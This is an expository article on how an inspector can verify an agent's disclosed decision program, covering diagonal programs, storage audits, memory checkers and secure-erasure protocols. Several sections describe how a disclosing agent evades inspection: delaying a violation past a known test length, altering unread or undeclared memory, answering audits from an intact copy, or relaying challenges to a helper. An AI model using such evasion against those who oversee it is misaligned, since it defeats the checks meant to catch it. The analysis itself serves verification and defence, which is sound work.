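The inspector would prefer something quicker, such as reading the code and spotting what it must do. Against a program written for the purpose, nothing quicker is always right. Let the diagonal program run the inspector on its own text, with the limit T, and then do the opposite of what the inspector predicts. If the inspector answers well before T, the program has time left to act on the answer and make it false. An inspector that is right about every program must therefore take at least a fixed fraction of T on this one. (The fraction depends on how much slower the inspector runs inside another program than it runs by itself.)

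The program hardly grows with the deadline T, because the only part that depends on T is the number itself. A program of a few hundred characters can therefore force an inspector to do an enormous amount of work. An always-correct check done in advance can be at most a constant factor faster than running the program in a sandbox (a closed environment that blocks the forbidden operation).

Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers, each against the diagonal program written for it, with limits of 8, 16, 32 and so on up to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that ran the program for the whole limit was right every time and took T + 1 steps. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that ran the program for half the limit, one that searched its text for the forbidden operation, one that tossed a coin and one that permitted everything. Against the half-limit gatekeeper, the program performed the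 forbidden operation three steps after the halfway point.

A finite memory also makes the question answerable in principle. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states. Once it returns to an earlier state without having defected, it will repeat the same loop forever and never defect. But 100 bits allow about 1.3 × 10³⁰ states. An inspector checking a billion states a second would need about 40 trillion years to examine them all.

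Franco and Gershenson reach a similar conclusion for agents that read and add to a record of limited length. An inspector that can only ask what the agent would do after a given record may have to ask about every record the agent can reach. With 20 entries and two possible values for each, that can mean 1,048,595 queries, and each further entry roughly doubles the number. The problem is still hard if the inspector has the agent's full description, because it is then "PSPACE-complete", meaning as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Computer scientists generally believe, but haven't proved, that such problems have no fast general solution.

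### How often ordinary programs cause trouble

All these results concern the worst case. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs to see how ordinary ones behave, 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. They ran on a simple machine whose instructions load, copy and compare numbers, add or subtract one, jump to another line, publish a number, return an answer or perform the forbidden operation. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps, between 4 and 4,096, and permitted it if it had not performed the forbidden operation by then.

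Only 1.6% of the programs ever performed the forbidden operation, and those that did usually did it early. At each program length, at least half of the violators had done so by step 6. Very short tests still wrongly permitted many of the longer violators. An 8-step test missed 30.2% of those with 24 instructions, a 16-step test missed 2.9%, and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. In the whole collection, a 64-step test missed two programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

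Longer tests did not remove every kind of error. Pérez-Acle also tested a confidentiality rule, under which a program must publish the same sequence of numbers whichever of two secrets it receives. From 64 steps upwards, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on the programs' length, and the share didn't fall as the test grew longer. The 5,434 programs it wrongly rejected at 4,096 steps all published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one run was ahead of the other wherever the test stopped.

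These figures probably make inspection look a little easier than it is. To score the test, Pérez-Acle needed to know what each program would do, and so counted only programs that stopped, fell into a recognisable loop, or had a text that showed what they would do. The excluded programs are the ones most likely to cause trouble. Random lists of instructions also don't much resemble an agent's decision procedure. Still, the result supports Pérez-Acle's conclusion that the obstruction is adversarial and not typical, since a program rarely delays its violation unless somebody has written it to do so.

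### Programs chosen so that an inspector can check them

The theorems rule out a method that works for every program, but the inspector only has to judge the program in front of it, and many programs are easy to judge. For example, a program consisting of the single line "cooperate" will clearly cooperate. An agent that wants the inspector's cooperation can therefore use a program that is easy to judge. Pérez-Acle also examined all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions over a small set of registers and constants. Sound methods determined whether the program was safe in 98.2% of cases, without error.

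The disclosing agent can also choose what to submit, so if the inspector rejects the diagonal program, an honest agent can submit a simpler one that makes the same move. Pérez-Acle makes this precise with a set that includes every program a gatekeeper must admit and no program it must reject. A gatekeeper that had to admit every compliant program would fail. If it only has to admit programs of some simple, recognisable form, it can admit all of them and nothing forbidden. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the inspector doesn't have to recognise every cooperator. It is enough for the two players to know of one acceptable program that both would be content to run. The copy-matching program is the extreme case, because its approved list contains only one text.

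But simple lists exclude many safe machines. In a separate experiment, Pérez-Acle classified every possible machine with three, four or five states and compared the result with the crudest safe rule, which admits a machine only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. The rule admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but 47.3% of those with five.

A list also fails to protect the inspector if it includes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Franco and Gershenson point out that the agent can then pass a forbidden program to the interpreter as data while calling only what is on the list. Banning interpreters is a problem for program games, because the grounded program works by running its opponent's text. It usually defects against a defector, even though its own text doesn't contain "defect". An inspector that banned interpreters would reject this program,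 which is one of the most robust conditional cooperators.

The disclosing agent can also make inspection easier by supplying the proof. Checking a proof is usually far quicker than finding one, and whoever designed a program knows best why it works. Computer scientists call a program that comes with such a proof "proof-carrying code". For example, the earlier program squared a number several billion times. If the disclosing agent also hands over the prime factors of the 600-digit number, the inspector can multiply them together to check them, then find the last remainder by a shortcut that takes a few thousand multiplications.

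Not every agent can supply a proof or a simple program. Whoever submits the Goldbach program has no proof. A company can't easily replace the habits of its staff with a ten-line program that makes the same decisions, and the designers of a large neural network may have no proof either. An unreadable submission gives the inspector some reason to suspect an agent that could easily have sent something simple, but it is much weaker evidence of bad faith if the agent had no simpler version.

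If hard cases are rare, that is a good reason to trust a short test on programs that nobody wrote with the test in mind. But an agent submitting a program to an inspector has a reason to look for programs that the test gets wrong, because it earns 5 if it gets a certificate and then defects. One of Pérez-Acle's templates counts down from a number d and performs the forbidden operation at step 2d + 3. If the inspector tests for 1,000 steps, d = 499 is enough to pass. Cryptographers have shown, under standard assumptions, that even an inspector with full access to the program cannot feasibly find some hidden behaviour.

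### When only the disclosing agent can model the other

The agent that picked d = 499 had to know how long the test would run. The diagonal program requires even more information, since it contains the inspector's whole code. How much can an inspector verify if the disclosing agent can model it, but it can't model the disclosing agent?

Suppose the inspector is sound, meaning it never certifies a program that will defect against it. Suppose also that it cooperates only with programs it has certified. However long the disclosing agent studies the inspector, it won't find a defecting program that the inspector will certify. The inspector gets 3 from a program it certifies and at least 1 from a program it refuses. But it can't certify programs it doesn't understand, so it loses their cooperation, which might have brought both sides 3.

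If the inspector relies instead on a test that is usually right, the same knowledge lets the disclosing agent choose a program on which the test is wrong. The inspector then cooperates and gets 0. A very low error rate on random programs does not protect the inspector, because the disclosing agent needs only one such program.

Whether the program or the inspector can model the other depends on how much memory and time each has. Pérez-Acle proves that an inspector that is always right about programs with m bits of memory must use more than about m bits. If it used much less, a program with m bits could run the inspector inside itself and do the opposite of what it predicts. An inspector that can run for longer than the program has the advantage because it can run the program up to the deadline, while a program that tries to run the inspector reaches the deadline without a verdict and has to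 make whatever move its code prescribes in that case.

Two agents of equal power can still predict each other. For example, two FairBots with the same search limit can each find a proof of what the other will do. Their predictions are correct because neither program uses the other's prediction to do the opposite.

An inspector with an imperfect test might try to be unpredictable. Random choices can't make it right about every program. Pérez-Acle shows that an inspector that tosses coins and is right about each program with probability at least 2/3 could be turned into one that tosses no coins and is always right, and no such inspector can exist. Secrecy doesn't change the theorem, since the program that defeats the inspector exists whether or not anybody knows how to write it. Secrecy does make that program harder to find, which may help a lot if the inspector relies on a short test. But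 an honest agent that doesn't know the test can't be sure in advance that its own program will pass. A sound inspector can publish its method, so that agents that want its cooperation can write programs it can certify.

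## An audit of storage that leaves some addresses unread

An inspector that has a program's whole text may still be unable to work out what the program will do. If an agent's storage is large, the inspector may not have time to read all of it. Suppose the agent declares what each address (each numbered location) in its storage holds. The inspector fully understands the declaration and knows that an agent with exactly those contents will reciprocate cooperation, so it only has to check that the storage matches the declaration. Assume for now that it checks by making queries, each of which returns the true content of one address.

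Changing the contents of a single address can change the agent's choice. A program for the imitation rule tests whether the inspector cooperated and then jumps to one move or the other. On the x86 processors in many desktop computers, the short instructions for "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" differ in one bit. Flipping that bit could produce an agent that defects against cooperators.

### Why the inspector has to read everything

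Let the storage have n addresses, and call it clean if each one holds what the agent declared. The inspector reports "clean" or "altered" and must be right about every possible storage. Suppose the inspector is deterministic, so each query depends only on the answers to earlier queries.

1. Run the inspector on clean storage. It reads some addresses and answers "clean".
2. Suppose it has read fewer than n different addresses. Then it has not read some address j.
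3. Alter the content of address j and nothing else.
4. Run the inspector again. Its first query is the same as before, because it has no answers yet. That query isn't about j, so the answer is the same too. The second query depends only on that answer, so it is also the same, and so on to the last query.
5. The inspector has now received exactly the same answers, so it gives the same verdict, "clean". This time the verdict is wrong.

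An inspector that is right about every storage must therefore read all n addresses when the storage is clean. This holds however it chooses its queries, because step 4 already lets each query depend on all the earlier answers. It also holds however much computing power the inspector has, even if it could solve the halting problem.

The argument depends on the agent being able to alter address j without changing anything else. If trusted hardware updated a checksum (a short summary of the contents) after every change, the inspector could read the checksum instead of every address. A checksum that the agent computes itself would not help, because the agent could leave the old one in place.

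### Finding an alteration and ruling one out

Each of the n addresses can be represented by a bit that is 1 if the address has been altered and 0 if it matches the declaration. The inspector then has to find out whether any bit is 1, which means computing the OR function of n bits. The query complexity of a function is the number of queries the best method needs in the worst case, however much it computes between them. Buhrman and de Wolf (2002), in *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity*, give the deterministic query complexity of OR as n, which is the highest possible for any function of n bits.

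A single read can prove that the storage is altered if it hits an altered address, but proving that the storage is clean takes n reads. There was a similar gap between catching a program that defects and certifying that it never will. However, n reads always settle whether the storage is clean, while no amount of testing was sure to settle whether a program would ever defect.

Buhrman and de Wolf's proof also covers alterations of several addresses at once. If altering any one of several separate blocks would change the correct verdict, the inspector must read at least one address in each block, because the agent could alter an unread block without the inspector noticing. Suppose the storage has a million addresses and a hidden subroutine would have to alter 100 in a row. The storage contains 10,000 separate blocks of that length, so the inspector needs at least 10,000 reads. That many is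 enough if the inspector reads every hundredth address, because any run of 100 includes one of those.

An agent that knows the schedule can evade this check by leaving every hundredth address as declared and writing its code to jump over them. If the 100 altered addresses can lie anywhere, the inspector can leave at most 99 addresses unread and still be sure of reading an altered one, which means making 999,901 reads.

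(A quantum computer could evaluate OR with about √n queries and a small chance of error, which is roughly a thousand for a million addresses. But the storage would have to answer queries about many addresses in superposition, and ordinary memory chips can't do that.)

### Reading addresses at random

An inspector that can tolerate some errors might read a random sample. Suppose it chooses 10,000 different addresses out of a million, after the agent can no longer change the storage. If x addresses are altered, the first read misses them all with probability (1,000,000 − x)/1,000,000, the second then misses them with probability (999,999 − x)/999,999, and so on. The probability that the whole sample misses them is the product of all 10,000 fractions, which is close to 0.99ˣ when x is small.

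| Altered addresses | Chance that the audit misses them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

*Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, applies the same calculation to files that clients keep with a storage company. If the company has damaged 1% of a file's 10,000 blocks, a check of 460 random blocks detects this more than 99% of the time. About 460 would also be enough for a file of a billion blocks, because the chance of detection depends mainly on the share of damaged blocks. Sampling works well against a company that deletes data to resell the space, since it has to delete a lot to gain much.

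An agent that wants to change its choice may need to alter only one address. To catch that alteration 99% of the time, the inspector would have to read 990,000 of the million addresses. Suppose the two are playing a Prisoner's Dilemma and the inspector cooperates unless it finds an alteration. An honest agent gets 3, while a cheat gets 5 if the audit misses the alteration and 1 if it doesn't. Cheating therefore has the higher expected payoff if the audit misses more than half the time. With 10,000 reads, this is true for any hidden subroutine that requires altering at most 68 addresses.

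Reading every address with equal probability is the best the inspector can do against an agent that knows the inspector's method. If the inspector makes 10,000 reads on average, the average address has a 1% chance of being read, so at least one address has a chance of 1% or less. An agent that knows the probabilities can alter that one, so reading some addresses more often than others can't raise the chance of detection above 1%.

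Letting the inspector sometimes reject clean storage does not help much either. Buhrman and de Wolf's survey includes a proof, due to Noam Nisan, for randomized methods that give the right verdict with probability at least 2/3 on every input. Such an inspector must answer "clean" with probability at least 2/3 when the storage is clean, and at most 1/3 when address j is altered. It can distinguish the two cases only by reading j, so it must read j with probability at least 1/3. This is true of every address, so the inspector must read at least n/3 of the n addresses on average, or about 333,000 out of a million.

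To protect files against small alterations, Ateniese and colleagues have the client use an error-correcting code to add redundant blocks, from which it can rebuild a few lost ones. Anyone who wants to destroy data then has to damage many blocks, which a random check is likely to detect. They report that, with reasonable settings, this improves the guarantee from about one failure in a hundred to one in ten billion.

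A decision procedure is harder to protect this way. For speed, practical codes work on small groups of blocks, and someone who knew the groups could permanently damage the file by destroying a few blocks in one group. The client therefore keeps the grouping secret. A storage company can keep a file without knowing how to decode it, but an agent has to decode its own program to run it, so it has to know the groups. The inspector would also need to trust the decoder, which the agent might have altered.

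### Checking each read as the machine makes it

An altered address affects the agent's choice only if the machine reads it. So an inspector that can watch the machine run may not need to examine all of its storage. It could place a checker between the processor and the storage to test each value before it reaches the processor.

Manuel Blum and colleagues introduced memory checkers of this kind in 1991. *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead*, by Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa, describes a checker as having a small trusted memory of its own. After each request, the checker either returns the correct value or reports a fault, with only a small chance of error.

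One kind of checker uses a hash function, which turns a text into a short fingerprint. If the function is good, nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same fingerprint. The checker computes a fingerprint for the contents of each pair of addresses, then one for each pair of fingerprints, and so on until a single top fingerprint is left. For a million addresses this takes 20 levels. The checker keeps only the top fingerprint and leaves the others in the untrusted storage. When the processor reads an address, the checker fetches the content and about 20 other stored values, and recomputes the top fingerprint from them. If the agent has altered the content, the result won't match the fingerprint the checker kept.

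Boyle and colleagues prove that no checker can do much better. Whatever cryptography it uses, a checker needs on the order of log n / log log n queries per request unless its trusted memory is nearly as large as the storage.

A checker that relies on no unproved assumption about what is hard to compute has to do far more work. Naor and Rothblum prove in *The Complexity of Online Memory Checking* that the size of its secret memory multiplied by the number of bits it reads per check must be at least proportional to n, the number of bits stored. With a million bits of storage and a secret memory of 1,000 bits, the checker must read roughly 1,000 bits per check. A simple design comes close to this limit by splitting the file into chunks, keeping a secret fingerprint of each, and reading a whole chunk whenever it has to verify part of one.

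This is consistent with the result that an inspector must read all n addresses, because someone still has to process the whole file once to compute the fingerprints. Afterwards, the checker verifies only the data the machine uses. That is enough for an inspector to predict a choice, provided it controls the path between processor and storage and knows that the processor can't get data from anywhere else.

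### Storage without a known limit

Now suppose there are infinitely many addresses, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. An inspector that always stops after finitely many reads leaves infinitely many addresses unread, and it will miss an alteration in any of them. An inspector that keeps reading the addresses in order will eventually find any alteration. But it can never report that the storage is clean, so in the terms used earlier, only "altered" is confirmable.

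A random inspector can give every address some chance of being read. For example, it could toss a coin until it gets heads, then read as many addresses, starting from the first, as it made tosses. It reads two addresses on average, but it reaches address 21 only if the first 20 tosses are all tails, which happens about once in a million audits.

Every inspector with a finite average number of reads has this weakness. Let E be the average on clean storage, and let pᵢ be the probability that the inspector reads address i. The average number of reads is the sum of these probabilities:

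p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … = E

For any small probability ε, at most E/ε addresses can have a probability of ε or more of being read, because otherwise the sum of the probabilities would exceed E. If the agent alters any other address, the inspector behaves differently than it would on clean storage only in runs that read that address, so the alteration raises the chance of the verdict "altered" by less than ε.

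With E = 10,000 and ε = 1/1,000, at most 10 million addresses have a chance of one in a thousand or better. Any set of 10,000,001 addresses therefore includes one that the inspector reads less often than that. (The probabilities also shrink towards zero if the inspector is certain to stop but has an infinite average number of reads. The finite average tells the agent how far it might have to look.)

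Real machines have limited storage, but an inspector that doesn't know how much a machine has can't plan to read a fixed fraction of it, and so faces much the same problem as it would with unlimited storage.

### What the agent has to know about its inspector

For every inspector that leaves an address unread, there is an alteration that defeats it. No single alteration defeats all such inspectors, since an inspector that reads only address 700,001, for example, will catch any change there. The alteration therefore has to be chosen after the inspector, and the same is true of the program that does the opposite of its inspector's verdict.

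The unread-address argument is therefore a diagonal argument in the broad sense, though computer scientists usually call it an adversary argument. It lacks the self-reference of the halting problem because the altered address doesn't run the inspector or respond to its verdict. The argument also fails if the inspector reads all n addresses, whereas an agent can write a new program to defeat each improved inspector of programs.

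An agent that hides something in storage also needs much less information about its inspector than the diagonal program, which contains the inspector's whole code. The agent needs only the number of one address that the inspector won't read, and it can manage even without that. If it alters one of a million addresses at random, an inspector that reads any 10,000 of them will miss the alteration 99% of the time, so keeping the list of reads secret is almost no use against such a small change.

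Keeping the list secret helps much more against large changes. An agent that knows the list can alter the other 990,000 addresses and still pass. Without the list, it would probably be caught if it altered even 500 at random. The inspector should therefore choose its addresses only after the agent can no longer change the storage.

A list of addresses is also hard to keep secret over repeated audits, because the agent sees the queries. It can then move its alterations to addresses that the inspector never checks. Choosing addresses at random doesn't remove this problem if some are more likely to be checked than others. Naor and Rothblum show that an adversary can learn the distribution of an inspector's queries if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) do not exist.

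If the inspector draws a fresh sample for each audit, with every address equally likely to be chosen, the agent can learn nothing useful from earlier audits. If one altered address stays where it is, each audit of 10,000 reads has a 1% chance of finding it, and the chance that every audit has missed it falls below 1% after 459 audits, or 4.59 million reads. The inspector could have read every address once with less than a quarter as many reads, if it could have stopped the agent from changing anything in the meantime.

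Knowledge can also help the inspector. Any alteration can be found with one read at the right address, so an insider who reveals that address enables any inspector to find it.

### Answers that come from the agent

So far each query has returned the actual content of the address. If the agent itself answers the queries, the inspector is relying on the agent's testimony. An agent that has altered address 700,001 can reply with the declared content whenever the inspector asks about that address, and so pass even an audit of all n addresses.

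The storage protocols that Ateniese and colleagues study have the same limitation if an inspector uses them to check a decision procedure. A company that answers the challenges correctly shows that it has the file, which is what its client wants to know. But an agent could answer them from an intact copy of its declared program while running a different one. The agent needs memory to store that copy, so an inspector might try to make it fill its memory with something else.

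A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *How could AIs see each other's source code*, includes two other ways to get evidence about a running program. One contributor, Max H, treats the question as empirical and suggests that an inspector could connect instruments to the processor, copy its memory, and reconstruct the program from the copy. The answers would no longer pass through the agent's own program, but the inspector would have to trust the instruments.

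Another contributor, PaulK, suggests that each party let the other check its logs at any time. The logs would have to agree with the declared source code and with everything the other party had seen the agent do. They would still be testimony, but faking logs that matched all of this would be harder than faking an answer to one query. PaulK notes that even convincing logs would not rule out something else running at the same time.

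### Addresses that aren't on the list

Suppose the inspector can read the storage directly and has time to read all n addresses, but it learned the number n from the agent. If the agent also has an undeclared address n + 1, the inspector never reads it. The earlier derivation then applies with address n + 1 in place of j, except that the inspector can't fix the problem by reading more declared addresses, because it has already read them all.

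Many hard disks let a user set aside a region that the disk then omits from the capacity it reports. An inspector that reads every address up to the reported capacity will miss the region. If it tries a higher address, the disk will return an error, just as it would if there were no storage there.

Nuclear inspectors have met the same difficulty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. By its own account, its system of material accounting gave reliable assurance that states' declarations were correct, but until the early 1990s had limited ability to show that they were complete. In 1991 the agency uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq. An interviewee in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series from the American national laboratory PNNL, says that verification starts with a declaration and that Iraq's was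 not very reliable.

A US Department of Energy timeline (2021) records that the IAEA's board reaffirmed in 1995 that inspections should verify both correctness and completeness. These correspond roughly to faithful and exhaustive disclosure, and the agency still reports on them separately. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 states had agreements that year giving inspectors access to additional information and locations. For 75 of them, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material or activity.

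The additional access matters because it gives inspectors evidence from outside the list of declared sites. An inspector of a machine likewise needs evidence of how much storage the machine has that doesn't come from the agent. The inspector might open the case and count the chips, check the manufacturer's records, or supply the machine. An upper limit is enough. If the inspector knows that the machine has room for at most n addresses, and has read n different ones directly, the agent has no unread address in which to hide anything.

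## A device that proves it has overwritten its whole memory

An inspector can test for a hidden program by giving the agent enough data to fill its whole memory, then asking for an answer that requires all of the data. The agent can't keep a hidden program in memory that it needs for the data, so the inspector doesn't have to find an address that an audit might miss. Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, designed this test for small devices such as wireless sensors, whose owners may want to replace an infected program by radio.

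Their device has a known amount of writable memory and a small read-only memory, which its software can read but not change. The read-only memory holds one routine that writes incoming data to the writable memory and another that reads the data and sends it back. The exchange has four steps:

1. The inspector sends a random string exactly as long as the writable memory.
2. After the whole string has arrived, the device sends it back.
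3. If the string is correct, the inspector sends the program that it wants the device to run.
4. The device confirms that the program has arrived.

If the inspector sends the program that the agent declared, the device then holds only that program. The disclosure is faithful and exhaustive at that moment because the inspector installed the program, but the inspector never learns what the device held before.

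### Why a hidden program leaves too little room

Let the memory have n bits, and suppose the device keeps s of them for a hidden program.

1. There are 2ⁿ possible strings, all equally likely.
2. The hidden program is the same whichever string arrives, so only the other n − s bits can record which one it was. They have at most 2ⁿ⁻ˢ possible contents.
3. Each of these contents leads to one reply, so the device can return at most 2ⁿ⁻ˢ different strings.
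4. The probability that the inspector's string is one of them is at most 2ⁿ⁻ˢ/2ⁿ, or 2⁻ˢ.

For example, if a device has three bits of memory and reserves one, the other two can hold only four different contents. There are eight possible strings, so the device passes at most half the time. Tossing coins doesn't help, because the device's average success rate over all sequences of tosses can't exceed its rate with the best sequence. A faster processor doesn't help either, because the limit depends on the number of possible memory contents, not the number of computation steps.

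A hidden program of 1,000 bytes takes up 8,000 bits, so the device passes with probability at most 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 10²⁴⁰⁸. It can achieve this maximum by storing the rest of the string and guessing the missing 8,000 bits. Even a device that keeps only one byte passes just once in 256 attempts. An audit that samples a few addresses, by comparison, will usually miss a single change.

The string has to be random. If the inspector instead asked the device to return its declared program, a cheating device could compress that program and use the space it saved. Perito and Tsudik mention an attack of this kind on earlier methods of checking a device's software. The device must also receive the whole string before it replies, or it could send each piece back on arrival and store none of them.

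### Sending less data

Sending a whole memory's worth of data in both directions is slow. Perito and Tsudik shorten the reply to a "message authentication code", a fingerprint that depends on a secret key as well as on the data. The last 128 or more bits of the string serve as the key. An ordinary fingerprint wouldn't do, because the device could update it as the data came in and discard the data. With the key at the end, the device can't start until it has stored everything else. (The guarantee now depends on the quality of the fingerprint function and no longer on counting alone.)

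On a MicaZ sensor with 644 KB of memory, the string took about 59 seconds to arrive. Computing the fingerprint took another 28 to 95 seconds, depending on the function. Perito and Tsudik also showed that the inspector doesn't have to send the new program separately. An encrypted program looks random to a device without the key, so the inspector can use it as the random string and reveal the key after the device has passed.

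Another shortcut is to fingerprint only a random selection of blocks, such as 512 out of 5,120. By Perito and Tsudik's formula, this detects 51 missing blocks about 99.4% of the time, although their paper prints 99.94%. But a hidden program of 1,000 bytes displaces only eight blocks of 128 bytes, and the formula gives about a 55% chance of detecting that. Karame and Li (2015), in *Secure erasure and code update in legacy sensors*, also tried to reduce the time and energy a sensor needs for these proofs.

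In all these versions, the inspector still sends the device as much data as its memory holds. An inspector that sends less can't rely on the counting argument. If it sends a 256-bit seed and tells the device to compute the filling from that, a cheating device could keep just the seed and recompute any part of the filling when asked. The inspector therefore has to make recomputation slow and put a time limit on the answers.

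Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs did this in 2011 with a network of numbered nodes joined by arrows. The device labels each node with a hash of the node's number and the labels of all nodes with arrows into it. It then fills its memory with the labels of certain nodes. To recover a label it has discarded, the device must recompute it from the labels that feed into it, which may in turn need recomputing. In a well-chosen network, this requires a long chain of hashes that any processor must compute one after another.

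In the 2011 protocol, the work grows with the square of the memory size. Karvelas and Kiayias consider this impractical for memories of several gigabytes (*Efficient Proofs of Secure Erasure*, 2014). In their protocols, the work grows only slightly faster than the memory size, and the inspector sends much less data than the memory holds. In exchange, they say, these protocols offer "slightly more relaxed security guarantees".

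Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) report in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* that the proof for the network version guarantees only that the device has overwritten at least 1/32 of its memory. For a device with 100 KB, that is about 3 KB. A cheating device may be unable to keep the other 97 KB, but nobody has proved this. Karvelas and Kiayias's other protocol assumes that the device can't compute a hash function while it answers questions, and Bursuc and colleagues know of no way to enforce this.

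### What the inspector has to know about the device

The inspector must learn the size of the memory from a source it trusts. If the device has 1,000 bytes more than the inspector believes, it can store the whole string alongside the hidden program and pass every time. Perito and Tsudik therefore assume that the attacker can't modify the hardware, and say that no software-only check can work in general if the attacker can modify it. The inspector also has to count every kind of memory. A MicaZ has two flash memories, a working memory and 4 KB for configuration data. If the inspector overlooked the configuration memory, the device could hide four 1,000-byte programs there.

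The other assumption is that the device gets no outside help. Otherwise it could forward the string to a helper, keep its hidden program, and pass on the helper's answer. Perito and Tsudik suggest that the inspector could jam other radio signals during the test. Trujillo-Rasua objects in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) that attackers can get around jamming, and that jamming may be illegal on some frequencies.

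When an inspector saves time by broadcasting one string to several devices, a dishonest device can ignore the string, overhear the fingerprint that an honest device sends back, and repeat it. Perito and Tsudik's remedy is to give each device its own key, so that each device's correct fingerprint is different.

### A helper that is too far away

Trujillo-Rasua proposed allowing a helper but assuming that it is at least a certain distance from the inspector. In a model that treats messages as indivisible symbols, no protocol works if that distance is zero, because a helper beside the inspector could pose as the device. For any greater distance, some protocol works. However, the model can't be used to calculate how likely a cheat is to succeed. Bursuc and colleagues also point out that a cheat could free some memory in Trujillo-Rasua's protocol by discarding data that couldn't be needed to answer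 any later question.

Bursuc and colleagues' own protocols come with numerical guarantees. In the simplest, the inspector fills the memory with random blocks and runs many short rounds. In each round, the inspector asks for one randomly chosen block and times the reply. The device passes if every reply is correct and arrives within a time limit. A radio signal takes a microsecond to travel to a helper 150 metres away and back, so a tight enough limit forces the device to answer before it can hear from the helper.

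The helper may have unlimited memory and computing power, and it may rewrite the device's memory between rounds. But it doesn't know which block the inspector will ask for next. This allows Bursuc and colleagues to use the counting argument again:

1. For any given memory contents, the device's answers to all m possible questions spell out one string of m blocks.
2. If the device keeps s bits for a hidden program, its remaining memory can spell out at most 2ⁿ⁻ˢ strings. Except with probability 2⁻ˢ, the inspector's string isn't one of them.
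3. In that case the device would answer at least one of the m questions wrongly, and the inspector asks that question with probability at least 1/m in each round.
4. The inspector chooses each question independently, so the helper gains nothing by changing the contents between rounds. Over r rounds, the device passes with probability at most (1 − 1/m)ʳ + 2⁻ˢ.

They also prove a stronger bound for larger hidden programs. Suppose a device has 100 KB of memory, divided into 3,200 blocks of 256 bits, and keeps a hidden program of 1,000 bytes. Their formula implies that at least 18 of its 3,200 answers will be wrong, except with negligible probability. The inspector then needs 1,225 rounds to reduce the device's chance of passing to one in a thousand. Bursuc and colleagues estimate that 128 rounds over Bluetooth would take around ten seconds, so 1,225 rounds would take about a minute and a half.

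An inspector deciding whether to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma may need far fewer rounds because, as with the storage audit, cheating benefits the device only if it passes more than half the time. A device with this hidden program has less than a 50% chance of passing 123 rounds.

The other two protocols by Bursuc and colleagues use a short seed and a network of labels, designed so that the device needs only slightly more memory to compute the labels than to store them. Similar protocols called proofs of space, which show that a powerful computer has set aside a given amount of storage, need considerably more memory than they certify. A cheating device could use the extra memory to hide a program.

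In an example from Bursuc and colleagues, a device with 100 KB of memory has a one in a thousand chance of keeping 6 KB of it through 112 rounds. This holds if a cheating device never guesses and the hash function is perfectly random. Their bound for devices that may guess is much weaker. If such a device can compute 15 hashes during a round, the bound gives no guarantee about hidden programs smaller than about 6 KB.

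### Seven protocols on three chips

Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, were the first to compare these protocols on the same hardware. They ran seven protocols on three Texas Instruments microcontrollers. A laptop about a metre away acted as the inspector, connected by Bluetooth. The two slower chips, the F5529 and FR5994, each overwrote 2 KB, and the faster CC2652 overwrote up to 8 KB.

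The times below are totals in seconds, using whichever hash function was fastest on that chip. The second column gives the share of memory that each protocol is claimed to overwrite, and the last gives the size of its code, excluding the hash function.

| Protocol | Share overwritten | F5529, 2 KB | FR5994, 2 KB | CC2652, 8 KB | Code (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | all | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.2 | 274–357 |
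| Karame and Li | all | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.3 | 1,023–1,353 |
| Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs | all | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 620–781 |
| Karvelas and Kiayias | 1/32 | 16.7 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 1,343–1,876 |
| Bursuc and colleagues, random blocks | 90% | 6.8 | 6.8 | 29.7 | 312–416 |
| Bursuc and colleagues, network | 90% | 31.1 | 13.3 | 8.7 | 1,182–1,610 |
| Bursuc and colleagues, lighter network | 90% | 18.3 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 1,181–1,644 |

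No protocol was best on every chip. Sending random data was quick on the two slower chips, which used a simple Bluetooth module, but slow on the CC2652, where every message passed through the many layers of a newer Bluetooth version. Sending 8 KB to that chip took 23 seconds, and at that rate filling all 440 KB of its memory would take about 21 minutes. The 2011 protocol did well because the memories were small, even though its computation grows with the square of the memory size. At 8 KB it was already slower than Karvelas and Kiayias's protocol.

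Gil-Pons and colleagues also note that the first two protocols in the table have no formal security proof. They recommend the 2011 protocol for small memories if the inspector can isolate the device. For large memories, if the inspector wants strong security, they recommend the lighter network when the link is slow and random blocks when it is fast.

The hash function often took up more memory than the protocol. BLAKE3, the fastest on the F5529, needed 22,796 bytes, about eleven times the 2 KB it helped to overwrite. SHA-256 needed only 2,254 bytes, but the 2011 protocol took 17.5 seconds with it instead of 10.0. The device can't overwrite this code while running it, so an inspector would want the code in read-only memory. That may be difficult on some chips. The MicaZ's processor can lock only 4 KB against changes, and Perito and Tsudik's simplest program took 11,314 bytes.

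The 90% figure for Bursuc and colleagues' protocols assumes 71 rounds, which leave a cheating device a one-in-a-thousand chance of keeping more than a tenth of its memory. A tenth of the full 440 KB is 44 KB, enough for a large hidden program. Raising the guarantee to 99% would take hundreds of rounds.

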